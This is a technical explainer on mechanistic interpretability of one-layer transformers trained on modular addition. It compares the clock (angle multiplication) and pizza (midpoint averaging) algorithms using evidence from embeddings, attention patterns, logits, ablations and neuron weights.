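# Clock and Pizza Algorithms in Modular-Addition Networks: Telling Them Apart from Weights, Attention and Gradients

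## Modular addition networks and the kinds of evidence about how they work

Modular addition keeps only the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number p, the modulus. For example, on a 12-hour clock, a meeting that starts at 10 and lasts 3 hours ends at 1, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. The task has become a standard test case in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out from a trained neural network's weights and activations which procedure the network carries out. The networks are small enough for a researcher to inspect in full, and because the arithmetic is well understood, the researcher can compare what they find inside a network with known methods.

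*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu et al., 2023) argues that networks trained on modular addition can learn two different algorithms. Some add the angles of two points on a circle (the clock), while others average the two points and read the answer from the direction of the midpoint (the pizza). *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) and *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken et al., 2025) argue that networks labelled clock and pizza carry out the same algorithm and differ only in its details.

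Modular addition has a reputation for being well understood, despite the dispute. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a workshop paper on modular multiplication, still describes the algorithm for addition as fully reverse-engineered.

### The task and the parts of the network

The input is a pair of whole numbers a and b, each between 0 and p − 1, and the network has to output a + b mod p. With p = 59, there are 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible pairs and 59 possible answers. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no information about size or order, so it has to learn from examples alone that 0 comes after 58.

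A network can fit its training pairs by memorizing them, so researchers test it on pairs held out of training. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained networks on 30% of the pairs for p = 113. The networks fitted the training pairs early, but their accuracy on the unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 passes through the training data, a delayed jump called grokking.

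The networks in the dispute are mostly transformers with a single layer. A pair passes through such a network in four steps.

The network first maps each number a to its own embedding E_a, a vector of 128 values in the networks of Zhong and colleagues. These vectors start out random, and training adjusts them. The network also adds to E_a a learned vector for the number's position, first or second.

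The attention layer then moves information about a to the last position, which holds b and is where the network gives its answer. It passes each number's vector through a learned linear map and takes a weighted sum of the results. Several "heads" do this in parallel, each with its own weights and maps. A skip connection adds the vector that was already at the last position to their output.

The third step is the ReLU layer, also called the MLP. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the attention outputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The result before this cut-off is the neuron's pre-activation.

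The last step is the unembedding, a matrix that turns the output of the ReLU layer into one score, called a logit, for each possible answer c. Q_abc is the logit for answer c on inputs a and b, and the network predicts the answer with the highest logit.

Of these steps, only the ReLU layer and attention can do more than add and rescale. The ReLU layer does this through its cut-off, and attention can do it only if its weights change with the inputs.

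### Models A and B

Zhong and colleagues based their argument on two reference networks whose architectures differ only at that second point. Both are one-layer transformers for p = 59 with width 128, four attention heads of 32 dimensions each, and 512 ReLU neurons. They were trained on a random 80% of the 3,481 pairs, about 2,785, and validated on the rest. Training used AdamW with learning rate 0.001 and weight decay 2, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero, and ran for 20,000 epochs, each using all the training pairs at once. Most runs ended with 100% validation accuracy, and Zhong and colleagues discarded the others.

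Model A has uniform attention: the weights are constant, whatever the inputs. Model B has ordinary trainable attention, which computes its weights from the inputs. To study the ground between them, Zhong and colleagues introduced the attention rate α, a number from 0 to 1 that enters the network through the formula

M′ = Mα + J(1 − α)

Here M is the matrix of attention weights that a head would ordinarily use, J is a matrix of the same size filled with ones, and M′ is the matrix the head uses instead. Suppose a head would give weight 0.8 to a and 0.2 to b. At α = 1 nothing changes. At α = 0.5 the weights become 0.9 and 0.6, and at α = 0 both are 1. Model A is the case α = 0 and Model B the case α = 1. (The weights in Model A sum to 2 where ordinary attention weights sum to 1, but later layers can absorb a constant factor of that kind.)

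At α = 0 the attention layer passes on the sum of the two embeddings after a fixed linear map, plus the vector for b from the skip connection. Zhong and colleagues point out that Model A is therefore close to a plain ReLU network without attention. At α = 1 each head multiplies the vectors by weights that depend on a and b, which makes a product of the two inputs possible. The two groups disagree, among other things, about whether trained networks make much use of this.

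Zhong and colleagues labelled Model A pizza and Model B clock, though a sentence at the opening of their paper's fourth section mistakenly reverses the labels. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues call the two architectures Attention 0.0 and Attention 1.0, after the attention rate. These names identify the design without implying which algorithm the network uses.

### Circular embeddings and frequencies

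Both groups agree on what training does to the embeddings in these networks. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and a plot of the 59 embedding vectors along the first two of these directions usually shows a circle. Up to rotation and scale,

E_a ≈ (cos(w_k a), sin(w_k a)), with w_k = 2πk/p

The whole number k is the circle's frequency, and it sets how far apart consecutive numbers lie. An everyday clock has p = 12 and k = 1, so consecutive hours sit next to each other. One of the circles in Model A has k = 17, which puts 1 at 17/59 of a full turn from 0, or about 104 degrees. The next number round from 0 is 7, because 7 × 17 = 119, which is one more than 2 × 59. The order round the circle is therefore 0, 7, 14, 21 and so on. Frequencies k and p − k give mirror images of the same circle, so there are 29 different circles for p = 59.

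Zhong and colleagues defined a circularity score, which measures how closely the first four principal components follow pure cosine waves, and counted a network as circular if it scored at least 99.5%. Models A and B both score around 99.8%. But only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained were circular, so the clock and the pizza describe only about a third of these networks. Others had embeddings that formed lines or more tangled curves, which they left for later analysis.

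A trained network represents the numbers on several circles, each in its own plane of the embedding space. In exact arithmetic a single circle would be enough, since for a prime modulus every number has its own point on the circle. On one circle, the Clock algorithm gives each candidate c the score cos(w_k(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the right answer. With p = 59, the candidates nearest the right answer are only 6.1 degrees away and score 0.994, so a small error anywhere in the network can change its answer.

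Nanda and colleagues work through an example for p = 113. Let x be the distance between a candidate and the right answer, which scores 1 at every frequency. At frequency 14, the candidates with x = 8 and x = 16 score 0.998 and 0.994, nearly as high as the right answer. At frequency 35, the candidate with x = 8 scores −0.990, so when the network adds the two waves, that candidate's total is about zero and the right answer's is 2. The candidate with x = 16 still scores 0.961 at frequency 35, but its score at frequency 52 is negative. Its total over the three waves is less than 1.4, compared with 3 for the right answer.

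How many frequencies does a network need? McCracken and colleagues treat the logits as a sum of m cosine waves with randomly drawn frequencies and prove a sufficient condition. With probability at least ρ, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than δm (a fraction δ of its own score) if

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For p = 59, a probability of 1/2 and a gap of 0.1, the right-hand side is about 3.3, so four frequencies suffice. This number grows only logarithmically with p. Solutions with one frequency exist, but McCracken and colleagues rarely found them, and did so at the edge of the training settings they searched.

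The main network studied by Nanda and colleagues relies on five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Removing any one of them from the logits raised the loss markedly, while removing everything else lowered it. Four more runs with different random seeds each used a different set of three or four frequencies. McCracken and colleagues report that networks with learned embeddings usually use three to seven. One-layer networks without learned embeddings use all the available frequencies, and McCracken and colleagues say they do not know why.

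At a small modulus, the few frequencies a network uses are no longer a small fraction of those available. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that at p = 31, where only 15 frequencies exist, networks trained in the ordinary way need 6.7 of them to reach 95% of their full test accuracy.

When Zhong and colleagues cut Model A's embeddings down to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, but with three circles it was 91.4%. They describe this as error correction, in which each circle compensates for the weaknesses of the others. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar effect among neurons. Each neuron gives a noisy signal at a single frequency, and combining many neurons with different phases (shifts of the wave) cancels the noise.

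The set of frequencies changes from one random seed to the next, so neither group treats a difference in frequencies as a difference in algorithm. They disagree about what the network does with each circle.

### Predictions, logits and internals

Model A and Model B both get every pair right, so we cannot tell them apart by their predictions. They do differ in their full tables of logits, which are also outputs of the networks and so can count as behaviour too.

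| Kind of evidence | What it consists of at p = 59 | Model A against Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 3,481 answers, one for each pair | Identical |
| Logits | 205,379 scores, 59 for each pair | Different |
| Internals | Weights, attention, neuron activations, gradients | Gradients differ; the neurons are a matter of dispute |

Researchers cannot tell the two networks apart from their predictions, because both give a + b mod 59 on all 3,481 possible input pairs. With most neural networks, a researcher who suspects that two of them work differently can look for a new input on which they disagree, but that is impossible here.

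Logits carry more information than predictions because many different tables of scores lead to the same predictions. Multiplying all 59 scores for a pair by the same positive number leaves the highest score highest, so a network may be far more confident on some pairs than on others without changing any answer. Zhong and colleagues found this sort of pattern in Model A, where the correct logit (the score of the right answer) depends strongly on the difference a − b. They did not see that dependence in Model B. This comparison requires only the scores and can be made without examining the network's internals.

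Internals require access to the network itself. They include the embedding vectors, the attention weights for each pair, and the activity of individual neurons. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined two trained networks that Zhong's group had published, one labeled Clock and the other Pizza, and report that neuron activity looks much alike in the two architectures.

Gradients also belong here, although they are computed from an output. The gradient of a logit with respect to E_a measures how the logit would change if the embedding of a changed slightly. The changed vector is usually not the embedding of any number, so the gradient describes the network at points that no real input reaches. Two networks could therefore agree on all 205,379 logits and still have different gradients. A difference in gradients is good evidence that two networks compute differently as functions of their embeddings,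 but a further argument is needed to show that they also differ in how they add the 59 numbers they were trained on.

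## The clock algorithm: adding angles by multiplication

On each circle, the clock algorithm does modular addition by adding angles. The embeddings put a at angle w_k a and b at angle w_k b, and the network computes the point at angle w_k(a + b). Angles repeat after a full turn just as sums modulo p repeat after p steps, so this point matches the right answer even when a + b is larger than p.

Nanda and colleagues found this procedure in a trained transformer and called it the Fourier multiplication algorithm. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes the name to the way the network adds angles, which is by multiplying sines and cosines at several frequencies. Fourier analysis is the study of functions as sums of such sines and cosines. Zhong and colleagues later called the procedure the clock.

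### From two angles to a score

The network has the coordinates of each point, not its angle. To add two angles from their coordinates, it needs two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

With x = w_k a and y = w_k b, these give the coordinates of the point for a + b. (The paper by Nanda and colleagues misprints the first identity, with cos(w_k a) twice in the first product.)

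On a 12-hour clock with angles measured from the point (1, 0), the number 10 is at 300 degrees, with coordinates (0.5, −0.866), and 3 is at 90 degrees, with coordinates (0, 1). To compute 10 + 3, the first identity gives the x-coordinate of the sum, 0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866, and the second gives the y-coordinate, (−0.866) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The point (0.866, 0.5) is at 30 degrees, which is the position of 1.

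The network then compares this point with the position of every candidate answer c:

cos(w_k(a + b)) cos(w_k c) + sin(w_k(a + b)) sin(w_k c) = cos(w_k(a + b − c))

In the example, the candidate 1 scores 1, its neighbours 12 and 2 score 0.866, and 7, on the opposite side, scores −1. This step also contains products, but c is not an input, so cos(w_k c) and sin(w_k c) are fixed numbers that training can store in the weights. The network's last linear map can therefore compute all the scores and add them up across frequencies.

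### Why adding is not enough

The difficult step is the one before, where every term is a coordinate of a times a coordinate of b. A network cannot produce these products with a weighted sum of coordinates. Such a sum has the form f(a) + g(b), so changing a shifts it by the same amount whatever b is. But the effect of a on cos(w_k(a + b)) depends on b. On the 12-hour clock, moving a from 0 to 6 lowers the cosine by 2 if b is 0, raises it by 2 if b is 6, and leaves it unchanged if b is 3.

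The clock therefore needs a nonlinear part that can multiply, which in a one-layer transformer could be the ReLU layer or attention. The ReLU layer has no multiplication built in, but a product is a difference of two squares, xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, and a group of neurons can approximate a square with a piecewise-linear function. Attention can multiply more directly. Zhong and colleagues call this use of attention crucial to the clock. They also use these products to derive that a logit's gradients with respect to E_a and E_b should differ, which became one of their tests.

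### How attention can supply the product

An attention head multiplies each number's value vector by an attention weight. If the weight depends on a and the value vector depends on b, the head's output contains a product of a function of a and a function of b. For example, if the weight varies as cos(w_k a) and the value varies as sin(w_k b), their product gives one of the four terms in the identities.

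Real attention weights are more constrained than this, because they cannot be negative and they sum to 1. The network of Nanda and colleagues shows how a head can multiply anyway. Its input has three tokens, a, b and an equals sign, and it gives its answer at the equals sign. Each head scores a and b from there. The equals sign is the same for every pair, so the score for a depends only on a and the score for b only on b. The head gives almost no weight to the equals sign itself (0.1% to 0.4% on average), so if a gets the weight A, b gets 1 − A. The weight A depends on the difference between the two scores, and Nanda and colleagues found that it closely follows

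A ≈ 1/2 + s(a) − s(b), with s(a) = α cos(w_k a) + β sin(w_k a)

where α and β are constants of the head (α here is unrelated to the attention rate). Writing V(a) for the value vector of a, the head's output is A V(a) + (1 − A) V(b), which expands to

1/2 [V(a) + V(b)] + s(a)V(a) + s(b)V(b) − s(a)V(b) − s(b)V(a)

The last two terms mix the inputs. Suppose that β is 0 and that one entry of the value vector is sin(w_k a). In that entry the two terms add up to

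−α [cos(w_k a) sin(w_k b) + sin(w_k a) cos(w_k b)] = −α sin(w_k(a + b))

One attention head can produce the sine of the summed angle exactly, along with some waves that depend on a alone or b alone. For the cosine, an entry equal to cos(w_k a) gives −α [cos(w_k(a + b)) + cos(w_k(a − b))], and a later layer has to remove the part that depends on a − b.

None of this can happen in Model A, where the attention weights are constant and the head can only add. Model B has trainable weights but no equals sign, so it produces its answer at the position of b, where the attention scores can depend on both numbers. Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with an equals sign and got very similar results.

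Trainable attention makes the clock possible but does not guarantee that a network will use it. Zhong and colleagues widened the network from 128 to 1,024, kept ordinary attention, and after several tries obtained a network that their tests classified as a pizza.

### The evidence of Nanda and colleagues

Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm so that they could explain grokking by tracking the algorithm's growth during training. Their main network, the p = 113 network trained on 30% of the pairs, has the same width and the same numbers of heads and neurons as Model B. They trained it for 40,000 epochs with weight decay 1. They concluded that the network memorized its training pairs in the first 1,400 epochs and built the general algorithm over the next 8,000. Accuracy on unseen pairs jumped only after that, while weight decay was removing what the network had memorized. *Understanding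 AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still treats grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated this kind of tracking most completely.

Evidence for the algorithm comes first from the matrix that maps the 512 neurons to the 113 logits. Only ten of its directions matter, a cosine and a sine for each of the network's five frequencies, and the rest has less than 0.55% of the matrix's norm. Nanda and colleagues then measured what the neurons contribute along each direction. For the cosine at frequency 14, they found the product of the two numbers' cosines with a coefficient of 44.6, minus the product of their sines with a coefficient of 43.6. Because the two coefficients are nearly equal, the result is almost exactly 44 cos(w_14(a + b)). In each of the ten directions, a single wave in a + b explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance. They also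 fitted the full table of about 1.44 million logits with a weighted sum of the five waves cos(w_k(a + b − c)), which explained 95% of the variance with only five adjustable numbers.

They also fit the activity of single neurons with degree-2 trigonometric polynomials, which combine the sines and cosines of a and b with products of two of them, such as cos(w_k a) sin(w_k b). For 433 of the 512 neurons (84.6%), a polynomial at a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues dispute that the products are needed, reporting that degree-1 polynomials, which have none, fit first-layer neurons best.

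An approximation can fit well and still miss what a network depends on, so Nanda and colleagues replaced parts of the network with their approximations and measured the loss on unseen pairs.

| Change to the network | Test loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Fitted polynomials in place of the 433 neurons | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Only the waves in a + b kept in the neurons | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Five-wave fit in place of the logits | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
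| Only the ten directions kept in the neurons' output | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| The ten directions removed from the neurons' output | 5.27 |

The last row is the most informative. Without the ten directions, the network does worse than one that gives every answer the same probability, which would have a loss of 4.73. The losses higher up the table are all tiny, so the improvements there matter mainly because they show that the approximations left out nothing useful.

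These replacements confirm that the neurons' output contains the cosine and sine of the summed angle and that the logits depend on them. They do not show where the multiplication happens, because a ReLU layer that computed the products itself would pass the same checks. Removing the attention heads raised the loss to 24.3, but this does not show where it happens either, since a and b can reach the equals sign only through the heads.

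The result held in most of the other networks Nanda and colleagues trained. With 40% to 90% of the pairs in training, the sum of waves explained 91% to 99% of the variance in the logits in all but one network. The exception, trained on 80% of the pairs, had only two frequencies, and the waves explained 63.9%. At p = 53 the networks learned the general solution only after they raised the weight decay from 1 to 5, and the waves then explained 88.5% to 98.2%. Networks trained with 20% dropout (switching off random neurons during training) instead of weight decay had the worst fit as a group, at 71% to 74%.

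### Periodic attention patterns

If a head multiplies this way, its weight on a should vary periodically with both a and b. This pattern is a signature of the clock, and a researcher can look for it in two ways. One is to run the network on every pair, record each head's weight on a, and plot the weights on a grid of a against b. For a head at frequency 35, the pattern repeats 35 times along each axis, and the weight is one half wherever a = b.

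The other way uses only the trained weights. Because a number's score depends on that number alone, multiplying the embedding matrix by the head's matrices gives 113 scores, one per number. Nanda and colleagues fitted a single wave to each head's scores, and it explained between 92% and 99% of the variance. The function that turns scores into attention weights is curved, but the product derived above needs it to be close to a straight line. When they replaced the function with its best linear fit, the test loss fell slightly, from 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.12 × 10⁻⁷.

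All four heads of the main network have periodic patterns, but only two of them multiply.

| Head | Frequency of its attention weights | Variance in the weights explained | Frequencies in its values | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 99.0% | Almost only 35 | Multiplies |
| 1 | 42 | 98.5% | All five | Amplifies |
| 2 | 52 | 99.1% | Almost only 52 | Multiplies |
| 3 | 42 | 97.9% | All five | Amplifies |

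Heads 1 and 3 have nearly the same values but opposite waves in their weights, so when one gives more weight to a, the other gives less. Their weights on a always sum to about 1, and the product terms cancel. This leaves the sum of the two numbers' waves, which the two heads amplify. Nanda and colleagues suspect that weight decay keeps the embeddings small and that the network uses these heads to compensate. A periodic pattern is therefore weak evidence on its own. A researcher also has to check that the head's values have the same frequency as its weights, and that no other head cancels the product.

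### How much of the multiplication attention does

By this count, attention multiplies at only two of the network's five frequencies, 35 and 52. Yet the neurons' output contains clean products at all five. The strongest are at frequency 42, with coefficients of about 67, compared with coefficients of 42 at frequency 35. The ReLU layer must therefore form most of the products at frequencies 14, 41 and 42 by itself.

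This agrees with the original account by Nanda and colleagues, in which the attention and ReLU layers together compute the summed angle. Later descriptions give attention a larger role. McCracken and colleagues describe that work as attributing the angle addition to attention, and Zhong and colleagues distinguish the clock from the pizza by whether attention does the multiplication. So a network can match the evidence of Nanda and colleagues without being a clock in this narrower sense at every frequency.

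More recently, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) found in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* that attention multiplied at every frequency their network used. They trained a one-layer diffusion transformer, which generates images by removing noise, on addition modulo 23. The letters A to W stood for the numbers, and the network had to draw the letter for the answer.

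Kim and colleagues measured the waves at several points in the network. The attention weights and the values each contained waves in a single number, at frequencies 1, 3, 7 and 9. At the input to the next layer, before its nonlinear step, products of waves in the two numbers had largely replaced these. Along the directions for the correct answer, the products matched the two identities, with 87% to 96% of the variance explained. Attention must have formed the products, because the only other nonlinear step came later. This shows that trained attention can form them at every frequency a network uses, but not that Model B's attention does, because Model B has a different design and task.

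*The Discrete-Log Clock* assigns attention a smaller role in modular multiplication. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, so multiplying two numbers amounts to adding their exponents modulo 112, and the network can use a clock with 112 positions. According to the paper, attention carries the waves of both inputs to the equals sign, so the ReLU layer would have to multiply them.

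## The pizza algorithm: averaging two points and reading the direction

The pizza algorithm uses the same circles as the clock, but it only adds the two embeddings, as Model A's constant attention does, and never multiplies them. The direction of the sum gives the answer. Zhong and colleagues chose the name because the averages of two points on a circle spread over its inside, like pepperoni on a pizza, and the answer depends on the slice in which the average falls.

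### From two points to a line

Two identities turn a sum of cosines or sines into a product:

cos x + cos y = 2 cos((x − y)/2) cos((x + y)/2)

sin x + sin y = 2 cos((x − y)/2) sin((x + y)/2)

With x = w_k a and y = w_k b, they give the sum of the two embeddings:

E_a + E_b = 2 cos(w_k(a − b)/2) · (cos(w_k(a + b)/2), sin(w_k(a + b)/2))

Half of this vector is the midpoint between the two points. The last bracket is a point on the circle at half the summed angle. The factor in front depends only on a − b and sets the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)|. The midpoint is near the edge of the circle when the two points are close together and near the centre when they are far apart.

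Halving the angle creates an ambiguity. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 13 are the same hour, but halving their angles gives 15 and 195 degrees, which are opposite directions. So each answer corresponds to a whole line through the centre. For example, six pairs of hours add up to 1. On a clock of radius 1, the midpoints of 12 and 1, 11 and 2, and 10 and 3 all lie at 15 degrees, at distances of 0.966, 0.707 and 0.259 from the centre. The midpoints of 7 and 6, 8 and 5, and 9 and 4 lie at the same distances on the other side. With p possible answers there are p such lines, and the points closest to any one line fill two opposite slices out of 2p.

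### Doubling the angle with absolute values

To score the candidates, the network has to treat opposite directions alike and undo the halving. It could do both by taking the absolute value of the midpoint's dot product with (cos(w_k c/2), sin(w_k c/2)), which measures how far the midpoint lies along the line for c. Zhong and colleagues report that this is uncommon, and that the networks they studied first double the midpoint's angle and then compare the result with the candidates, as the clock algorithm does.

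Let the midpoint be (x, y), at distance L from the centre and in direction t. Its coordinates are L cos t and L sin t, and the difference of their absolute values is L(|cos t| − |sin t|). This is close to L cos 2t, because

|cos t| − |sin t| = cos 2t / (|cos t| + |sin t|)

and the denominator always lies between 1 and 1.41. The two curves peak and cross zero at the same angles, and they never differ by more than about 0.17. The doubled angle 2t is w_k(a + b), whichever of the two opposite directions the midpoint has. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives the sine in the same way, so the network can compute a new point (u, v):

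u = |x| − |y| ≈ |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| cos(w_k(a + b))

v = |x + y|/√2 − |x − y|/√2 ≈ |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| sin(w_k(a + b))

The last linear map then scores each candidate:

u cos(w_k c) + v sin(w_k c) ≈ |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| cos(w_k(a + b − c))

This is the clock's score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. ReLU neurons suit the calculation because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so eight neurons are enough for the four absolute values.

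For 10 + 3 on the 12-hour clock, the midpoint of (0.5, −0.866) and (0, 1) is (0.25, 0.067), which is 0.259 from the centre in the direction 15 degrees. The formulas give u = 0.250 − 0.067 = 0.183 and v = 0.224 − 0.129 = 0.095. The new point lies at about 27 degrees, close to the 30 degrees that exact doubling would give, so the nearest hour is 1. The scores are 0.206 for 1, 0.183 for 12 and 0.174 for 2. The correct answer scores only 0.02 higher than the runner-up, compared with 0.13 for the clock algorithm.

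These formulas can miss the doubled angle by up to 3.2 degrees. This doesn't matter on a 12-hour clock, where the hours are 30 degrees apart. At p = 59, where neighbouring answers are 6.1 degrees apart, the error on a single circle is just large enough that a neighbour scores higher than the correct answer for some sums. Trained networks approximate the angle better because they use many more terms than these four absolute values.

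### Opposite points and the use of several circles

The method breaks down for 9 + 3. The two points are (0, −1) and (0, 1), so their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which has no direction. The same happens to every pair of hours six apart. Zhong and colleagues call these antipodal pairs the Achilles' heel of the pizza. The six pairs have six different sums (2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12) but the same midpoint.

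Zhong and colleagues prove that any linear combination of the coordinates of a and b that treats the two numbers alike equals cos(w_k(a − b)/2) times some function of a + b. A network that adds the embeddings before its first nonlinear step therefore starts with this factor. Later layers could remove it, because a ReLU layer can treat a and b differently in different regions, but Zhong and colleagues still found it in their trained networks. They identify a pizza algorithm by this factor rather than by a particular arrangement of neurons.

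At p = 59 no two numbers are exactly opposite, since 59 is odd. The closest case still leaves the midpoint only 0.027 of the radius from the centre. Using several circles helps because each frequency puts different pairs of numbers opposite each other. Model A's three main circles have frequencies 17, 3 and 44, and the formula gives these distances from the centre for the worst pairs on each:

| Difference between a and b | Frequency 17 | Frequency 3 | Frequency 44 |
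|---|---|---|---|
| 26 or 33 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| 10 or 49 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 2 or 57 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.03 |

Every pair that is nearly lost on one circle keeps a usable midpoint on at least one of the others.

The factor still leaves a trace when a network uses every available frequency. He and colleagues analyse this case for neurons that square their input instead of applying ReLU, so that the factor becomes a squared cosine. The score on one circle then splits into three waves:

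cos²(w_k(a − b)/2) cos(w_k(a + b − c)) = ½ cos(w_k(a + b − c)) + ¼ cos(w_k(2a − c)) + ¼ cos(w_k(2b − c))

Summing the scores over all frequencies gives a peak at the right answer and two peaks half as high at 2a and 2b. For 5 + 9 modulo 23, the network would score 14 highest, with smaller peaks at 10 and 18. It can widen the gap between the highest peak and the other two by increasing its weights.

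### Accompanying pizzas

Model A also has a more specific remedy, in which each of its three main circles has a partner with twice the frequency. Zhong and colleagues call this partner an accompanying pizza. Doubling the frequency doubles every angle, so numbers half a turn apart on the main circle land on the same point of the partner. For instance, two numbers that differ by 26 are almost opposite at frequency 17 but next to each other at frequency 34.

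The midpoint on the partner circle is cos(w_k(a − b)) · (cos(w_k(a + b)), sin(w_k(a + b))), where w_k still belongs to the main circle. It already points along the full summed angle or directly away from it, so the network needs no absolute value here. It takes the dot product with (cos(w_k c), sin(w_k c)) and reverses the sign, which gives

A_c = −cos(w_k(a − b)) cos(w_k(a + b − c))

For 9 + 3, both numbers lie at 180 degrees on the partner circle, so their midpoint does too. Reversing the midpoint's sign gives the direction of 12, the correct answer.

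The reversed sign lowers the right answer's score when a and b are close together. If a = b, the right answer scores −1 on the partner circle and +1 on the main one, so the partner must have less weight. If the partner has a quarter of the main circle's weight, the right answer's combined score ranges from 0.25 to 0.75 as the distance between a and b varies, compared with 0 to 1 for the main circle alone.

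Zhong and colleagues isolated each accompanying circle in Model A and found that this formula explained between 97.2% and 97.7% of the variance in the resulting logits. With all six circles the network answers every pair correctly. The main circles reach 99.7% without their partners, and the partners reach only 16.7% without the main circles. (The 91.4% reported earlier for three circles came from a harsher change, which kept only the first six principal components of the embeddings. Removing the partners presumably left the smaller components in place.)

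The accompanying circles therefore matter little in the finished Model A, but they seem to matter more early in training. After 600 epochs of training, removing one from a network with constant attention lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that these circles form early to cover the antipodal pairs, and that weight decay later shrinks them until the network barely uses them.

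### Reading the algorithm from the weights

The evidence so far comes from formulas and from changes to the embeddings. Zhong and colleagues also traced the procedure through the weights of one trained network, which has a simpler design than Model A and no attention. It adds the two embeddings, passes the sum through two linear maps, each followed by a ReLU layer, and ends with the unembedding.

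The embedding and unembedding matrices contain matching circles, which have the same frequency and so the same order of numbers. Each matching pair runs a separate copy of the pizza algorithm with little interference from the others. The embedding circle supplies the points for a and b, and the network compares its result with the points on the unembedding circle.

The second ReLU layer does nothing useful. Most of the values that reach it are positive, so they pass through unchanged. When Zhong and colleagues removed the layer, accuracy stayed at 100% and the loss fell slightly, from 6.20 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.89 × 10⁻⁷. Without it, the network amounts to one ReLU layer between two linear maps.

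Zhong and colleagues rewrote the weights in terms of the principal directions of the embedding and unembedding to see which hidden units are used for which circle. The weights then form blocks. Most hidden units have sizeable weights on only two input directions and two output directions, and these belong to one pair of matching circles.

The first circle has 44 such units. If (x, y) is the sum of the two embeddings on this circle, the first unit computes ReLU(0.530x − 1.135y + 0.253), and the other 43 have the same form with different numbers. The network multiplies each result by an output weight and adds the products. Zhong and colleagues fed in points (cos t, sin t) from around the circle and found that the total for the first unembedding direction closely follows 8 cos(2t + 2). The 8 is only a scale factor, and the added 2 (in radians) only reflects how the circles are rotated, so the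 44 units double the angle.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later found the expected input in Model A. Two principal components explain more than 99% of the variance in the pre-activations of the neurons tuned to frequency 17. The pre-activations form a disc when plotted on those components, which is the shape that results from adding two points on a circle.

### The ReLU layer as numerical integration

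A list of 44 units shows that the layer doubles the angle without explaining why those weights do it. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, point out that both Nanda's and Zhong's groups established what the ReLU layer does by running it on every input. They looked for a rule in the weights instead. Their networks are one-layer transformers for p = 59 with an equals sign and constant attention of 1/2, which makes them close relatives of Model A. (Their background section describes the attention rate the wrong way round, with constant attention at 1.)

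Most neurons in their main network respond to a single frequency, which explains more than 96% of the variance in the neuron's pre-activation. A neuron with phase φ receives cos(w_k(a − b)/2) cos(w_k(a + b)/2 + φ), up to scale, and its output weights form a wave in c at frequency k. This wave's phase is almost exactly 2φ (R² > 0.99), and the neurons' phases are spread roughly evenly around the circle.

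Leaving out the factor for the distance between a and b, the sum over neurons then approximates the area under a curve:

∫ ReLU(cos(w_k(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(w_k c + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w_k(a + b − c))

Here φ runs over a full turn. The network estimates the integral numerically, with each neuron contributing one rectangle whose height is the value of the curve at the neuron's phase and whose width comes from the size of its weights. This works because applying ReLU to a cosine wave adds a component at twice the original frequency. The output weights oscillate at that doubled frequency as φ varies, so the other components cancel when the network adds up the neurons. The formulas for u and v above are a coarse version of the same sum, with absolute values at only four phases, 45 degrees apart.

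The 44 units of Zhong and colleagues follow the same rule. If a unit's input weights have length r and point in direction θ, doubling the phase predicts an output weight proportional to r cos(2θ + 2), where the 2 is the turn found above. For the first five units this gives:

| Input weights on x and y | Direction θ | r cos(2θ + 2) | Actual output weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.530, −1.135 | −65° | 1.21 | 1.326 |
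| −0.164, −1.100 | −98° | 0.15 | 0.179 |
| 1.210, −0.370 | −17° | 0.21 | 0.142 |
| −0.478, −1.072 | −114° | −0.47 | −0.458 |
| −1.017, 0.799 | 142° | 1.02 | 1.101 |

Yip and colleagues measured how well the rectangles match the integral in their main network, which uses frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. The error was between 3% and 5% of the integral's typical size. They also derived upper bounds on the error from the weights alone. The slope of the curve never exceeds 2, so the widths of the rectangles limit how far their sum can be from the integral. These bounds are much looser, between 48% and 70%, but they are below 100%, the level at which they would be worthless. Yip and colleagues attribute the gap to their incomplete understanding of how the network places its rectangles.

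The pattern is common but not universal. Of 151 networks trained from different random seeds, 100 had the same main frequency in the input and output of every neuron. In 78 of those 100, the output phase was close to twice the input phase at every frequency the network used. In 54, the phases were spread roughly evenly. The rectangles matched the integral to within 10% for 82% of the circles in the 100 networks.

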